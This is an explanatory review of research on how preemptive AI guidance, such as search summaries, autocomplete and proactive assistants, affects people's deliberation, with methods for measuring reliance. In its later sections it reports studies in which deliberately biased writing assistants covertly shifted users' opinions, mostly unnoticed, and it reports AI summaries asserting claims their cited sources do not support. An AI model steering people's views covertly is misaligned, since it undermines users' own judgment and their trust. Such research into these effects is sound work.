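# Measuring whether preemptive AI guidance reduces people's own deliberation in everyday use

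## What preemptive guidance is and which parts of a person's thinking it can replace

Preemptive guidance is advice that a computer system shows a person before they have asked for it or reached their own answer. The most familiar example in 2026 is the AI summary at the top of search results. Someone types "why does my calf ache at night", and an explanation appears above the links before they have opened a page or settled on a guess. The worry is that people who get answers this way do less of their own deliberation, which is the work of gathering information, weighing options and deciding whether they know enough to answer.

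Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports for the Pew Research Center that 77% of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes. How often the summaries appear depends heavily on how the search is worded. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries through Google over 40 days in spring 2026 and got an AI Overview, Google's name for its summary, on 13.7% of them. Queries phrased as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the rest, and queries that began with "how" produced one 84.3% of the time. The rate for health queries was 26.6%, though the sample included only 278 of them. The summaries therefore appear most often for open questions, where a reader would otherwise have had the most to piece together.

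It is harder to establish what readers do after seeing an AI answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,653 US adults in April 2025. Among those who look up health questions online, 65% said they always or often follow links after an AI answer, and 8% said they rarely or never do. Pew Research Center (2025) instead used browsing records from 900 adults in March 2025. People clicked on result links less often when a summary appeared, and they very rarely opened its sources. The two findings do not flatly contradict each other, since Pew's records cover searches of every kind and people may take more care with health questions. Still, the gap is wide enough that self-reports of following links need to be checked against other evidence.

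### Who starts the exchange, and when the advice arrives

Discussions of unasked advice often conflate whether the system or the person starts the exchange with whether the advice arrives before or after the person has an answer. Researchers who want to establish the timing ask people to record a first answer before they see any advice. Combining these two distinctions gives four cases.

| | Before the person has an answer | After the person has an answer |
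|---|---|---|
| **The system starts** | A search summary; a code editor that fills in the next few lines | A grammar checker that underlines a finished sentence; a hospital system that warns a doctor about an order just entered |
| **The person starts** | Asking a chatbot about a symptom with no idea yet what it might be | Asking a chatbot to check a conclusion already reached |

Only the top left cell is preemptive guidance. The bottom row is advice on request, which is also common. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, reports that 29% of US adults use AI chatbots for health information at least monthly.

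Suppose researchers compare people who see a search summary with people who work out an answer and then consult a chatbot. They could not tell whether any difference came from the summary being unrequested or from its arriving early. People can also ask for advice before thinking about a question. Someone who opens a chatbot the moment a question occurs to them skips forming their own answer first, like someone who reads a summary. However, they have noticed the question themselves and decided that they wanted help.

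Search is hard to classify in this scheme because the person did type something. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) separates AI health information that people encounter by chance from information they actively seek, and counts search engines as active seeking. That makes sense for studying what people were looking for, but a study of deliberation needs to consider whether they asked for an answer or for pages to read. Xu and colleagues point out that people choose to open a chatbot, whereas Google builds its Overviews into the default search page. A search summary is therefore unrequested advice if the criterion is whether the person asked for an answer.

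Newer assistants are more clearly preemptive. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an app, in research preview since October, that sends its user a short brief each morning, monitors their connected apps through the day and messages them when something needs attention. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December 2026) announces the expansion of a similar assistant to Plus subscribers worldwide and promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a television drops $300 in price a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Meta has a competing product, Muse, which Forlini (2026) compared with dots in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* when OpenAI first announced them in September.

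### The steps of deliberation

Breaking deliberation into steps helps show which parts of it preemptive guidance can replace. A person notices a question, gathers information, generates possible answers, weighs them, judges whether they know enough to choose one, and checks the result. In practice people loop back through these steps, but separating them is useful because different kinds of guidance affect different steps, and a measure of one step can miss effects on another.

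The person with the aching calf thought of the question without help, but the user in OpenAI's television example never wondered about the price. A preemptive assistant can take over noticing, and with it some of the weighing, since Anthropic built Duet to "decide what needs you, what can wait". This replacement is hard to study because when the software leaves an item out of the morning brief, the user sees nothing to check or disagree with.

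A search summary mainly replaces gathering and weighing. Google's AI Overviews cite a median of eight references, or eleven for health queries, so the reader gets a digest of more sources than most people would read about a sore leg. Autocomplete and coding assistants mainly replace generating options. A writer who pauses for a word, or a programmer who pauses before a function, immediately gets a suggestion to accept or reject. Because there is usually only one suggestion, they may never compare it with alternatives.

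Judging whether one knows enough is the least visible step. A person who reads three medical pages that disagree has a reason to keep looking, or to leave the question open and call a doctor. Declining to answer because one does not know enough is called suspension of judgment, and disagreement between sources can prompt it. A person who reads a single fluent paragraph instead does not see the disagreement. In a sense, Google has also already judged whether enough is known. As Xu and colleagues report, the company shows an Overview only where its systems have "high confidence in the quality of the responses", and it does not publish the thresholds.

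Guidance that arrives after a person has come up with their own answer mostly replaces checking. For example, a writer who uses a grammar checker still works out what to say and how to say it, but does less of the proofreading.

In each of these cases the person can still do the step. For example, someone can read the summary and open six pages anyway. Whether people do so has to be measured, because it cannot be inferred from the product's design.

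### Offloading, reliance and loss of skill

The standard term for handing mental work to something outside the head is cognitive offloading. In their 2016 review *Cognitive Offloading*, the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert defined it as using physical action to change a task's information-processing requirements and reduce cognitive demand. Examples include writing a shopping list and tilting one's head to read a sideways label. Risko and Gilbert treat offloading largely as a choice, based partly on how well people think they would manage unaided.

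Preemptive guidance only partly fits this definition. Writing a list is an action someone takes to offload, but a person who sees a search summary has to scroll past it or look away to avoid offloading. They may never consider whether they could manage the task themselves.

Three neighbouring terms need to stay separate from offloading. Reliance means acting on advice, and a person can rely without offloading, by working a problem through in full and then adopting the machine's answer anyway. For numerical questions researchers measure reliance as the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first answer to advice that the person travels:

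weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and finishes at 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measures how far they moved toward the advice, but not whether they thought about it or whether moving was wise.

Automation bias is a pattern of error in which people accept an automated cue instead of looking for themselves, so they act on the machine's mistakes and miss what it failed to flag. The most direct measure is the follow rate on wrong advice, which is how often people adopt wrong advice when they see it. Some researchers use the stronger phrase "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny.

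Deskilling, finally, is a lasting loss of unaided ability after a period of using a tool. Writers on AI often treat offloading as though it led directly to deskilling. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought*, Gesnot (2025) describes offloading as handing memories, calculations and decisions to algorithms, and in the same sentence warns that it could weaken faculties people no longer exercise. The warning may be right, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. For example, a shopping list reduces how much a person has to remember, but it would take a separate study to show that people who write lists end up with worse memories.

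### Three outcomes that can come apart

Preemptive guidance might lead people to think less or decide worse in the moment, or leave them less able to do tasks on their own later. Each possibility calls for different evidence. To study thinking, researchers look at process traces, which are recorded signs of how someone reached a decision, such as time taken, pages opened or edits made. To judge the quality of decisions, they need questions with known answers or outcomes they can follow up. To measure later ability, they need an unaided test, in which people do a task without the assistant.

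Thinking less, getting a wrong answer and losing the ability to find the answer unaided can each happen without the others. A traveller who reads a correct summary of a visa rule thinks less than someone who searches a consulate's website, but reaches the same right answer and could still do the search next year without a summary. Another person reads a wrong summary about a medicine and spends half an hour comparing it with other pages, but still gets the answer wrong because the summary sounded authoritative and they explained away the discrepancies.

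Later weakness can occur on its own, though this is the hardest case to picture. A programmer may put as much effort into reviewing suggested code as they once put into writing it, and still make sound decisions and ship good software, but get worse at starting from an empty file because they no longer practise it.

A study that finds one outcome therefore does not establish the others. Researchers can easily treat one as evidence of another, because clicks and seconds are simple to record, while a follow-up test six months later is hard to run.

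### When thinking less is reasonable

Less deliberation is not in itself harmful. People routinely rely on pharmacists, timetables and dictionaries, and would be worse off working everything out themselves. Suppose a person would get the right answer with probability *p* after thinking it through, the advice is right with probability *q*, a right answer is worth *V*, and the time and effort of thinking are worth *c*. Deferring has the higher expected value whenever *qV* is greater than *pV* − *c*. This is true for any source at least as accurate as the person. It is also true for a somewhat less accurate source if the stakes are low enough, because the expected loss from lower accuracy is then smaller than the value of the time and effort saved.

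A person can also take the advice and check it. Xu and colleagues broke 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 separate claims, about 13 per summary, and compared each claim with the pages cited for it. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 4.1% conflicted with the cited text or rested on sources that conflicted with each other, and the cited text did not address the remaining 7.0%. An unsupported claim may still be true, and a cited page may be wrong, so 11% is only a rough estimate of the error rate. If we use that estimate and assume that a check takes two minutes and catches half of all errors, checking a claim is worthwhile when acting on a mistake would be worse than losing about 36 minutes (2 ÷ (0.11 × 0.5)). By that measure, it is clearly worth checking whether a painful calf could be a blood clot, but not when an awards show ends.

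This argument's weak point is its assumption that people know how reliable the advice is on the question in front of them. The credibility of the cited sources is the obvious cue, but a poor one. Xu and colleagues found that the sites Overviews cite are more credible on average than the ordinary results beside them (0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but that source quality had little to do with whether the claims matched the sources. A reader who sees a respected hospital's name next to a sentence learns little about whether the hospital's page supports it. So deferring can be rational in general even if a given person defers on the wrong questions. To detect that, a researcher has to know when the advice was wrong.

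An older objection, which applies even when the guidance is accurate, is that some judgments may be worth making because they are one's own. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Immanuel Kant complained of people who have a book to understand for them, a pastor to supply their conscience and a doctor to decide their diet. Most readers today will find the complaint about conscience persuasive and the one about the doctor puzzling. A vote, an apology or a decision to forgive someone loses part of its point if the person has merely adopted a recommendation, however good. It is much less clear that a patient loses anything by accepting an expert's view of what a symptom indicates.

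A single subject can raise both factual questions and questions about personal priorities. A medical question usually has a factual part, such as how often a treatment works, and a part that depends on the patient's priorities, such as how much tiredness they would accept for an extra year of life. Advice can answer the factual part and leave the other to the patient, but a summary that ends in a recommendation answers both. Preserved judgment is the degree to which people with an assistant still form, check and correct their own answers. The risk of advice answering both parts is a reason to care about preserved judgment even when people's decisions are no worse, but not a reason to maximize it on every question.

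### Field settings, and a study of imagined help

In a field setting, people go about their ordinary activities, such as searching for information, answering email or treating patients. A field experiment also randomly assigns who gets the guidance, so that other differences between the groups even out. Most experiments on advice have instead taken place in laboratories or online panels, where the researcher supplies the task.

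Results from such studies may not carry over to everyday use for several reasons. Participants with an assigned question have little to lose from a wrong answer. They have usually agreed to read whatever appears on the screen, whereas at home they could scroll past it. They use the assistant only once, so they have not developed the trust or habits that come with repeated use. Researchers studying how people handle wrong advice often supply far more of it than a commercial product would, which can make participants more wary. People who know that someone is watching may also think harder than usual, an example of measurement reactivity, which is a change in behaviour caused by measuring it. Field studies are more realistic but have other drawbacks, chiefly that nobody may know the right answer to the questions people bring.

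*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two experiments on how people react to unasked help, in which participants imagined themselves in short written scenarios. In the first, 761 full-time US workers pictured themselves preparing a client presentation. Some read that they had asked for help and others that help arrived unasked while they worked, and the helper was either ChatGPT or a human colleague. Participants then rated how threatening the help felt, using statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". When help was unasked, the average threat rating rose from 1.83 to 2.83 for the colleague and from 2.37 to 2.70 for ChatGPT, a small effect. Willingness to accept ChatGPT's help fell from 5.43 to 4.91.

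The second experiment, with 571 workers, tested two kinds of unrequested help from an AI add-on for PowerPoint. In one version, the add-on offered to help and waited for permission. In the other, it had already produced a draft. An offer replaces far less thinking than a draft because it contains no answer, but the two had similar threat scores (2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the draft, compared with 2.47 for help on request). The implication that they needed help seems to be what bothered people.

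If this holds in everyday use, it eases the worry about lost deliberation, because people who resent unasked help and turn it down still have to think for themselves. But Harari and Amir measured intentions, as they acknowledge, and nobody in either study had a real presentation to finish. Unlike a pop-up, a search summary also implies nothing about the reader's competence and doesn't have to be accepted. Harari and Amir cite a 2016 workplace field study by Liao and colleagues in which proactive help often went unused, but that assistant came years before software that could produce a draft good enough to send.

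## Comparing advice shown before and after a person's own answer

Researchers can test whether early advice changes people's answers by varying when it appears. In the basic experiment, everyone does the same task with the same advice. A randomly chosen half see the advice alongside the task, as readers of a search summary do. The other half record their own answer first, then see the advice and may change their answer. Because the groups are random, a difference in final answers that is too large to be chance must come from the timing of the advice, from recording a first answer, or from both, and this design can't separate the two effects.

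### Measuring how far advice moves people

For people who answer first, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is the change in their answer divided by the gap between their first answer and the advice. It is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it exactly. The ratio becomes unstable when the first answer is already close to the advice. Someone who starts at 99, sees 100 and finishes at 104 has a weight of 5. Most researchers cap the value at 1, but Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) capped it at 5 in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* to capture people whose final answer is more confident than the advice.

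Averages can also mislead, since an average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or that 30% of people adopted it outright and the rest ignored it. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked crowdworkers to answer questions on a sliding scale, such as which city a photograph showed. Only 34% to 54.5% of answers moved noticeably after the advice, depending on the task.

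How far people move toward advice also depends on their initial estimate. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 people estimate the chance that someone in a photograph was over 21, then showed them an AI recommendation and let them revise. When the AI recommended "over 21", people who had already put the chance above about 62% barely moved on average, while those who had been surest that the person was not over 21 moved most. A weight on advice measured with one set of questions may therefore not hold for another set where people start with different opinions.

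For preemptive guidance there is a more basic problem. People who see the advice first have no first answer from which to measure their movement, and asking them afterwards what they would have said is no substitute, because they have already seen the advice. The way round this is to vary the advice at random and compare group averages:

influence of advice = (average final answer with high advice − average final answer with low advice) ÷ (high advice − low advice)

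Suppose people estimate the number of seats in a photographed lecture hall, and chance decides whether the advice is 80 or 120. Invented results might look like this:

| | Average final answer, advice of 80 | Average final answer, advice of 120 | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice comes first** | 88 | 112 | 24 ÷ 40 = 0.6 |
| **Person answers first** | 94 | 106 | 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3 |

People shown 80 and people shown 120 should have the same opinions on average before the advice, so the difference in their final answers can be attributed to the advice. The calculation doesn't use a first answer, so it works whether the advice comes before or after a person's own answer. However, it only gives a figure for the group, not for each person. Vodrahalli and colleagues varied advice in a similar way for other reasons, shifting it by 20% of the scale half the time, either towards the right answer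 or away from it.

When people choose between options instead of giving a number, researchers can compare how often they choose an option with and without advice to choose it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) also captures partial influence by sorting doctors' choices into plans that the AI mentioned, plans one step away in fluid volume or blood-pressure medication, and all other plans.

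In the lecture hall example, the advice has twice as much influence when it comes first. This shows that the order changed people's answers, but not that anyone thought less. People who saw the advice of 120 first may have studied the photograph for just as long and counted a shadowy back row that they would otherwise have left out. They may also have been right to rely on the advice, if it was usually more accurate than their own estimates. Part of the gap may come from the people who answered first, who may have been reluctant to change their answer of 100 and given good advice too little thought. Researchers need process traces and the true number of seats to tell these possibilities apart.

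### Anchoring and its exceptions

The usual explanation for the influence of early advice is anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People start from a value they have just seen and adjust away from it, but not far enough.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found a similar pattern in online shopping. They asked 278 US adults to consider buying four products for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading Amazon's description, again after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or a set of actual reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. Wang and colleagues made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgments. On a five-point scale, a summary moved people's attitudes in its own direction by about 0.39 points when it came after the reviews and about 0.89 points when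 it came before them. The reviews had similar influence in either position. Participants nevertheless rated the reviews as more helpful, so asking them what influenced them would have been misleading.

Everyone in this experiment had rated the product before seeing a summary, which suggests that forming an opinion first does not cancel the effect of order. However, they based that opinion on little more than a seller's description, and people may be less willing to change a view they put effort into forming.

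*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared the two orders in five studies and found that people who saw advice first gave fewer answers close to it than people who had answered first. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, those who answered first were more accurate, were less swayed by bad advice, and did not move away from good, middle-of-the-road advice. Both orders led to better decisions than no advice. Distance from the advice is therefore a poor sign of independent thought, since people can move away from a good suggestion and give a worse answer.

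### What happened when radiologists answered first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of the two orders among experts doing a task close to their usual work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and judged which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 0.6 or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the X-ray. The other eight saw it only after recording provisional diagnoses, which they could then revise.

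Radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings when they saw its output before giving their own answer and 89% when they saw it after. Much of this agreement was on findings that were plainly absent, because most dogs have few of the 33 findings and every answer on the form defaulted to "no". When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists reported it 71% of the time if they saw the output before answering and 65% if they saw it after. The gap came mostly from findings that did not need urgent care (76% against 65%). It was small for critical findings (67% against 65%), perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully themselves.

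Fogliato and colleagues also used the 0.6 threshold to estimate the flag's influence without randomizing the advice. A finding that scores 0.61 is much like one that scores 0.59, but only the first is flagged. By comparing findings just above and just below the threshold, they estimated that a flag raised the chance of a radiologist reporting the finding by about 24 percentage points when the AI output came before the radiologist's own answer and 11 points when it came after. The same approach could work for commercial products that show guidance only above some confidence level, if the company shares the scores.

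Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output rarely changed their minds, revising 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They may have already thought the cases through, or seen no point in reopening them. The AI was right on 94% of findings, compared with 90% for this group and 91% for radiologists who saw its output before answering, so it is not clear that ignoring it was wise. On findings with relatively clear answers, seeing the output first raised accuracy slightly when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and lowered it slightly when the AI was wrong (62% against 66%).

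The evidence on effort does not clearly favour either order. Both groups spent an average of just over three minutes per image, although one group had an extra step. When radiologists found something the AI had not flagged, those who saw its output first wanted a colleague's opinion in 11% of cases, compared with 6% for those who answered first. This suggests that early advice did not just stop them from thinking. But all these differences are uncertain because one group had eight people and the other had 11, and no dog's treatment depended on the answers.

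### Making people slow down

Recording a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing, the use of design features that make people think at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such features with 199 online participants. People looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer before it appeared.

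When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if the suggestion appeared at once and 48% of the time under cognitive forcing. They chose the right ingredient in 8% of these cases with immediate suggestions and 27% under forcing. People with no AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing prevented a little under half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice. Across all questions, accuracy was about the same with immediate suggestions (56%) and forcing (57%), and higher than with no AI (42%).

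Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three forcing designs. This gives no reason to think that writing down an answer helps more than a button or a delay, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. The benefits also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the rest, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, and that increase could easily be due to chance.

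More time can also help when the advice is already on the screen. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed 47 people a student's details alongside an AI prediction of whether the student would pass a class. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a prediction that had been correct. People disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions about 10% of the time, however long they had. The extra time seems to have helped people reject bad advice without making them more likely to reject advice in general.

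More time can have the opposite effect when people answer first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people with more time were more likely to give up their own first answer and accept the AI's. Together, the two experiments suggest that people with less time are more likely to keep whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own.

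Whether advice works better before or after a person's own answer may depend on how much time they have. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports that access to a large language model from the start helped people who were short of time but could harm the work of those who had time to think. Participants who began with the model also developed fewer distinct arguments than those who first worked alone. An experiment that compares the two orders under only one time limit could miss this reversal.

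### Advising only when it is likely to help

Cognitive forcing slows people down even when the advice is good. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tried withholding advice unless it was likely to improve on the person's own answer. Their 1,096 participants estimated the risk that criminal defendants would break their release terms if freed before trial. After each first answer, a second model predicted whether that answer or the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth. Participants saw the algorithm's estimate only when the model predicted it was closer, which happened 37% of the time.

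On a score from 0 to 1 that penalises large errors most heavily, people with no advice averaged 0.719. Those who always saw advice after their first answer averaged 0.770, and those who saw it selectively averaged 0.781. Noti and Chen knew how each case had turned out, so they could also simulate perfect selection, which averaged 0.825. Their actual method achieved a modest gain by showing people less advice.

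People also responded far more strongly to advice that appeared only some of the time. Noti and Chen calculated influence in the same way as weight of advice, and it averaged 0.81 with selective advice and 0.32 when advice always appeared. Choosing better moments to give advice explains little of this difference, because influence was still 0.77 in a group that received advice at random times. Within that group, people who happened to see less advice followed it more closely. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, though their design could not establish its cause. If the effect holds outside the laboratory, an experiment that gives advice on every question will underestimate the influence of a summary that appears on one search in seven.

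This method cannot fix search summaries in their current form, because the model requires the person's own answer to determine whether to give advice.

### Recording when advice actually arrives

People may already have decided by the time they see advice that was meant to come before their decision. Mastrianni and colleagues saw this in a study of emergency care. Medical staff from six US health systems listened to descriptions of injured children and decided under time pressure whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, an AI recommendation appeared after the description ended.

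In about a third of the decisions assigned to receive a recommendation, participants never saw it because they had answered and moved on before it appeared. This happened in 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation and 31 of the 102 with an incorrect one. Participants also gave many of the remaining answers before the recommendation appeared, and only 15 of these changed from wrong to right after a correct one appeared. This may be one reason Mastrianni and colleagues detected no difference in accuracy between cases with correct and incorrect recommendations.

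When some people answer before seeing the advice, its average influence is smaller than its influence on those who see it. For example, if advice has an influence of 0.3 on people who see it and a third of people never do, the average is 0.2. Leaving out the early answers would not fix this, because people probably answer early when a case is easy or they feel sure, so the remaining cases would be harder than average. It is safer to log when the advice became visible and when the person entered, changed and submitted each answer. Researchers can then report the result for everyone they assigned to receive advice, along with the share who saw it in time.

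In everyday use, it is also harder to tell whether advice came before or after a person's own answer. A search summary may load after someone has clicked a link, or the person may have decided before typing the query. Someone at home can consult a chatbot in another tab before filling in the researcher's form, so their first answer may not be unaided.

### Why a first answer is not a neutral baseline

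Asking people for a first answer makes them think, which is why Buçinca and colleagues used it as a treatment. In a field study, first answers are therefore not a reliable record of what people would have thought without an assistant. Because of this effect, called measurement reactivity, comparing people who must answer first with people who see a summary at once could exaggerate how much thinking the summary displaces. Some people who saw the summary might not have thought about the question at all without it.

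Asking people to answer before they see advice can also create an opinion where there was none. People sometimes approach a decision with hardly any prior knowledge (Yaniv et al., 2012). If a form makes them guess, they may then defend the guess. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their evidence and their confidence before seeing a language model's output, but leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or entrench a wrong first idea. The form should at least accept "I don't know", particularly since *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people give this answer less often when they have AI advice, even when the advice is wrong.

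Thinking first may also change the advice. Reif, Larrick and Soll argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025) that people who have thought deeply about a decision are more likely to reveal their own view when they ask for advice, which can anchor the adviser. Someone who has just written down "probably a pulled muscle" might likewise include that guess in a chatbot prompt and get a different reply than a neutral question would have produced.

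Repeated use causes another problem, because a regular user's first answer may already reflect the assistant's earlier advice. Noti and Chen's participants gave a first answer every time, but those who always saw the algorithm's estimate afterwards began to imitate it. People without advice predicted zero risk for a defendant in 10.5% of their predictions, and these predictions were more accurate than their average. The algorithm never estimated zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting zero in their own first answers. Among people given selective advice, the figure stayed at 11.0%.

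Constant requests for people's own answers could also drive them away. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who says consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. If the least patient users leave a study, those who remain will look more thoughtful than the public.

A better plan for field studies is to ask for a first answer in a random subset of cases, perhaps one in ten, and to select each case only after the person has entered a question, so that they cannot prepare. The selected cases provide first answers and weights of advice, while the others show behaviour closer to normal. Researchers can estimate the effect of asking by comparing a measure logged in both groups. If people open a source page in 30% of the cases where they are asked and 20% of the others, asking has raised the rate of checking by ten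 percentage points.

When requests are randomised from case to case, a request on Monday may make someone think harder on Tuesday. To detect this, the study also needs a group that never receives the request. If that group opens a source page only 14% of the time, then occasional requests have raised checking even in cases without one, and 14% is the better estimate of what people ordinarily do.

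## Autocomplete: how unasked suggestions change what people write and think

Autocomplete is the form of preemptive guidance people have used longest. Engineers first built word prediction for slow typists and people with motor impairments, and phone makers later turned it on by default. Email programs added suggested phrases and short replies, and Chrome and Edge now offer completions too. Suggestions appear mid-sentence, sometimes several times a second, so researchers can't ask people for a first answer before each one. Instead, they usually have people write with and without suggestions, then compare the texts, the logs of accepted suggestions and sometimes the writers' opinions afterwards.

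### How a suggestion can act on a sentence

Suppose someone is writing about whether social media is good for society, types "The main problem is" and stops to think. Without help, they would search their memory for examples, choose one, put it into words and judge the result. With autocomplete, "that it makes teenagers lonely" appears in grey after a second or two, before they have come up with an option of their own. Reading it interrupts their search, so the examples they were about to recall may never come to mind. Accepting it takes one key, which is easier than thinking of their own ending and typing it. They still have to judge the suggestion, but they may only ask whether they disagree with it, not whether it is what they most wanted to say.

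For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an AI assistant. They replayed each session, pausing it to ask what the writer had been thinking. One recalled, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another said that coming up with an idea took more effort than reading one and deciding whether to agree. A third had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants still felt in control, since they could delete anything they had accepted. However, people can misremember their own thoughts, and the assistant was deliberately one-sided to make any influence easier to spot.

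### Shorter and more predictable captions

The first good evidence that even single-word suggestions change what people write came from a study of photo captions. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020), 109 people each captioned 12 photographs on a touchscreen keyboard. They each wrote four captions with three suggested words always visible, four with no suggestions, and four with suggestions that appeared only when the software gave them a high probability.

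Arnold and colleagues called a word predictable if the software would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter. This definition also works for captions that people wrote without suggestions, so the comparison does not depend on counting taps. The average caption looked like this:

| Keyboard | Predictable words | Unpredictable words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No suggestions** | 7.9 | 6.7 | 14.6 |
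| **Suggestions always visible** | 8.3 | 5.6 | 13.9 |
| **Only confident suggestions** | 7.5 | 5.8 | 13.4 |

Constant suggestions reduced the number of unpredictable words per caption by about one (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.6). Arnold and colleagues propose two ways this could happen. A writer who would have typed "hitter" may see "man" and use that instead, or a writer about to type "a green tennis court" may see "tennis" after "a" and leave out "green". Skipping words like this would also explain why the captions got shorter. In 69% of the captions that people wrote without suggestions, the software would have offered the word after the next one at least once, so there were many opportunities to skip a word, but this doesn't show that people did so.

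Participants liked the suggestions, found the task less demanding with them, and left fewer typing errors in their captions. Omitting "green" from a caption also does little harm, and describing a photograph hardly involves forming an opinion.

### Assistants with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied how suggestions affect opinions rather than word choice. They asked 1,506 US adults to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third had no assistant. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. A separate group of 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence.

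On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average opinion in people's posts about 0.29 points toward its own side, or half a standard deviation. Few participants simply let the assistant write for them. Overall, participants wrote 63% of their sentences alone and took only 11.5% entirely from suggestions.

Participants then answered a survey without the assistant. 35% of those who had written alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Both assistants shifted survey answers by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most participants did not notice the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

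### Saving effort or changing minds

People may accept suggestions to save typing without changing their views, especially if they are paid participants who want to finish quickly. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people who finished in under 160 seconds moved furthest toward the assistant's side (0.38), compared with 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes. Convenience probably explains some of this difference, but the comparison can't show how much, because the experiment didn't assign writing times and accepting suggestions itself makes writing faster.

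In the caption experiment, people wrote their longest captions when they had to type every letter. This is one argument against a pure convenience explanation, because people who only wanted to save taps would be expected to write their shortest captions then. The survey is stronger evidence, because ticking "good" takes no more effort than ticking "bad". But the shift in the survey was less than half the size of the shift in the writing, measured in standard deviations, so part of the change in the writing may have been convenience, though a single survey question and a set of judged sentences are not directly comparable.

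Jakesch and colleagues also lacked a reliable record of what people believed before the task. They asked about earlier beliefs only afterward, to keep people from feeling committed to an answer, but by then the assistant had already affected the replies.

A 2026 follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues addressed several of these gaps. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some saw autocomplete suggestions in favour of testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Those with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so exposure to the arguments does not seem to explain the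 whole shift. However, people could skim the list once, while the suggestions kept appearing just when they were looking for something to say.

About 30% of the autocomplete group accepted no suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. Convenience cannot explain their answers, because they saved no typing. They chose whether to accept suggestions, so comparing them with other participants is less reliable than comparing randomly chosen groups. But people who reject every suggestion are probably more likely to disagree with the AI from the start, which would tend to hide a shift toward its view rather than create one.

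The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people with the biased assistant moved toward the AI's position, while the control group's did not change. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told reporters that "nothing helped," according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

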